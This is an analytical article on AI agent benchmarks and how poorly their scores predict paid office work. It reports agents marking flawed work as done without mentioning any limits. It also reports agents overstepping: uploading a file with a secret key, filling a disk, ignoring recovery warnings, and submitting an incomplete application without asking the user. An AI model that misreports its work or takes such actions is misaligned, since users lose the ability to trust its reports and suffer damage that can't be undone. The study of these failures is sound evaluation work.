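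The office scores are strong evidence that leading agents can operate ordinary software. Five of the tested models, including Terra and Opus 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder, but found no fair way to separate the leading models by their browser skills. Most of the points these models lost were on two tasks that require the agent to follow a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, the top four models each scored at least 99.5%.

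Most of the remaining errors came from misreading the screen. Across the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited, misreading caused 48% to 100% of the lost points, depending on the model. An agent that reads 68 as 63 can type 63 into the right cell, save the file correctly and still deliver a wrong spreadsheet. Misinterpreting a result is also a common mistake in MCP-Atlas.

The agents' own reports seldom revealed these losses. In 349 (87%) of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. The final message is therefore a poor guide to which files the user needs to check. The agents may not have known of the errors, since an agent that misreads a number has no obvious reason to doubt it.

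Retrying helps only to a limited extent, because some errors recur every time. For four models, including Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong in every attempt. A different tool may help more. When the leading models could edit the files with code instead of a browser, their scores rose by two to three points and the cost fell by half to two thirds.

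### From test scores to paid work

An agent that scores 98% on spreadsheet tasks can't necessarily do 98% of a financial analyst's job. On MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, the best result listed by Snorkel AI is 15.8%, or 16 of 101 expert-written tasks, for Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness. In ChatGPT, Astra passed eight tasks, or 7.9%. The leading score on Agents' Last Exam, a broader test of professional work, is 47.5%.

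A high score on one tool-use benchmark can be a poor predictor of how well a model does desktop work. On MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 78.2% of tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 75.3%. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests desktop work, Gemini's partial score was 30.6% and GPT-5.5's was 49.5%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*. Alibaba reported Gemini's result and XLANG Lab reported GPT-5.5's, so differences in testing may explain part of the gap.

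None of these scores comes from paid work. Arena's Agent Mode comes closer, because people bring their own tasks. In August, Claude Opus 5 ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol there, as it does on ThinkingBox. This agreement is weak support for ThinkingBox's ranking, since two rankings of the same two models would match half the time by chance. Arena's results also depend partly on whether users notice errors.

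A stronger study would give several agents the same sample of real jobs and record whether the clients accepted the work, how long people spent correcting it and what damage any errors caused. It could compare the agents' ranking on these jobs with their ranking on a benchmark. If the rankings matched, the benchmark would be useful for choosing an agent even if it overstated how much work the agent could do. The benchmark would also need a representative mix of tasks to predict the share of jobs done well.

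OSWorld 2.0 has realistic tasks, but they don't cover a representative sample of jobs. Its developers match the tasks to occupations and their wages. This shows what kinds of work the benchmark covers, but not how well an agent would do that work for an employer. About 90% of the tasks come from a small group of trained annotators, who learned each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to use widely.

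The need for a clear grade also affects which tasks a benchmark contains. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued that AI's performance shows a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. A program can verify that a spreadsheet cell contains the right total, but it is much harder to verify that a company chose the right strategy, or that a support agent calmed an angry customer without promising too much.

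If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, agent benchmarks will tend to overstate how well agents do at work in general, because the benchmarks leave out many open-ended tasks. ThinkingBox's developers and XLANG Lab both revised or removed tasks when they could not settle what counted as a valid result. Developers can also train agents on automatic checks, which may widen the gap between benchmark scores and how well agents do at work in general.

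Verifiable tasks can be hard, as the 15.8% result on MBABench shows. Even when a long task has a clear correct answer, an agent may have to choose the right assumptions and keep dozens of figures consistent. The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks is also hard to measure, because without an agreed standard, two experts may disagree about whether an agent did an open-ended task well.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. A hotel whose agent handles nearly every test request correctly might still need to decide who approves exceptions, checks refunds and is responsible for mistakes. Benchmark scores are of little use for estimating how long such changes take.

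### Abilities that few tasks test

Many of the problems that make office work difficult, such as changing goals, appear in only a few benchmark tasks. ThinkingBox's users never change what they want, and MCP-Atlas gives the agent a single request. In ten of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks, the situation changes while the agent works, as with the email about the expense claim. But getting new information about a claim is different from having the user decide halfway through not to submit it. If the user does that, the agent has to work out which finished steps to reverse and which to keep.

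Conflicting sources appear in 39 of OSWorld 2.0's tasks, but a score on those tasks doesn't directly measure how well agents resolve conflicts. An agent may fail before it reaches the conflict or find a way around it. XLANG Lab therefore reviewed the trajectories of three models and recorded whether each agent handled the difficulty, failed because of it or never faced it. A controlled test could include two versions of each task, one with an outdated document and one without. The difference in success rates would show how much the conflict adds to the difficulty.

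Few tests measure whether agents can undo mistakes. ThinkingBox's strict grading is reasonable for a company that wants no mistakes, but it gives an agent no credit for noticing one and limiting the damage. A separate test could start after a mistake has been made. For example, the traveller's booking might already have been changed from a suite to a deluxe room, and an unauthorised refund paid. The agent would have to restore the booking, deal with the refund and record what happened.

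Some mistakes can't be undone by restoring the old state. In one OSWorld 2.0 attempt, an agent uploaded a project, including a file with a secret access key, to a code-hosting site. Deleting the file afterwards would not make the key secret again. A good agent would tell the user and arrange for a new key, and a grader would have to check that it did both.

Only six tasks in OSWorld 2.0 test whether an agent asks the user for help. In one, an application for a visa document lacks financial evidence, and weaker agents submit it without asking for the missing papers. On the six tasks, Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%, but a different result on a single task could erase Opus 4.7's lead. BFCL has more tasks with missing information, but Liu and Han found that its grader gives no credit for a sensible question.

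Agents also sometimes continue when they should stop. One OSWorld 2.0 agent found that the computer had only about 398 MB of free space, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. Another repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored warnings about recovering documents. In about a third of 216 attempts by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the agent bypassed the interface that a user would see. This can be harmless, but checking only the finished file doesn't show whether the agent should have asked first.

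The office test measures how often agents report flawed work as done, but an agent could reduce that figure to zero by adding a warning to every file. A useful test of whether agents ask questions and stop when they should would also count warnings on correct work and questions the agent could have answered from the documents it already had.
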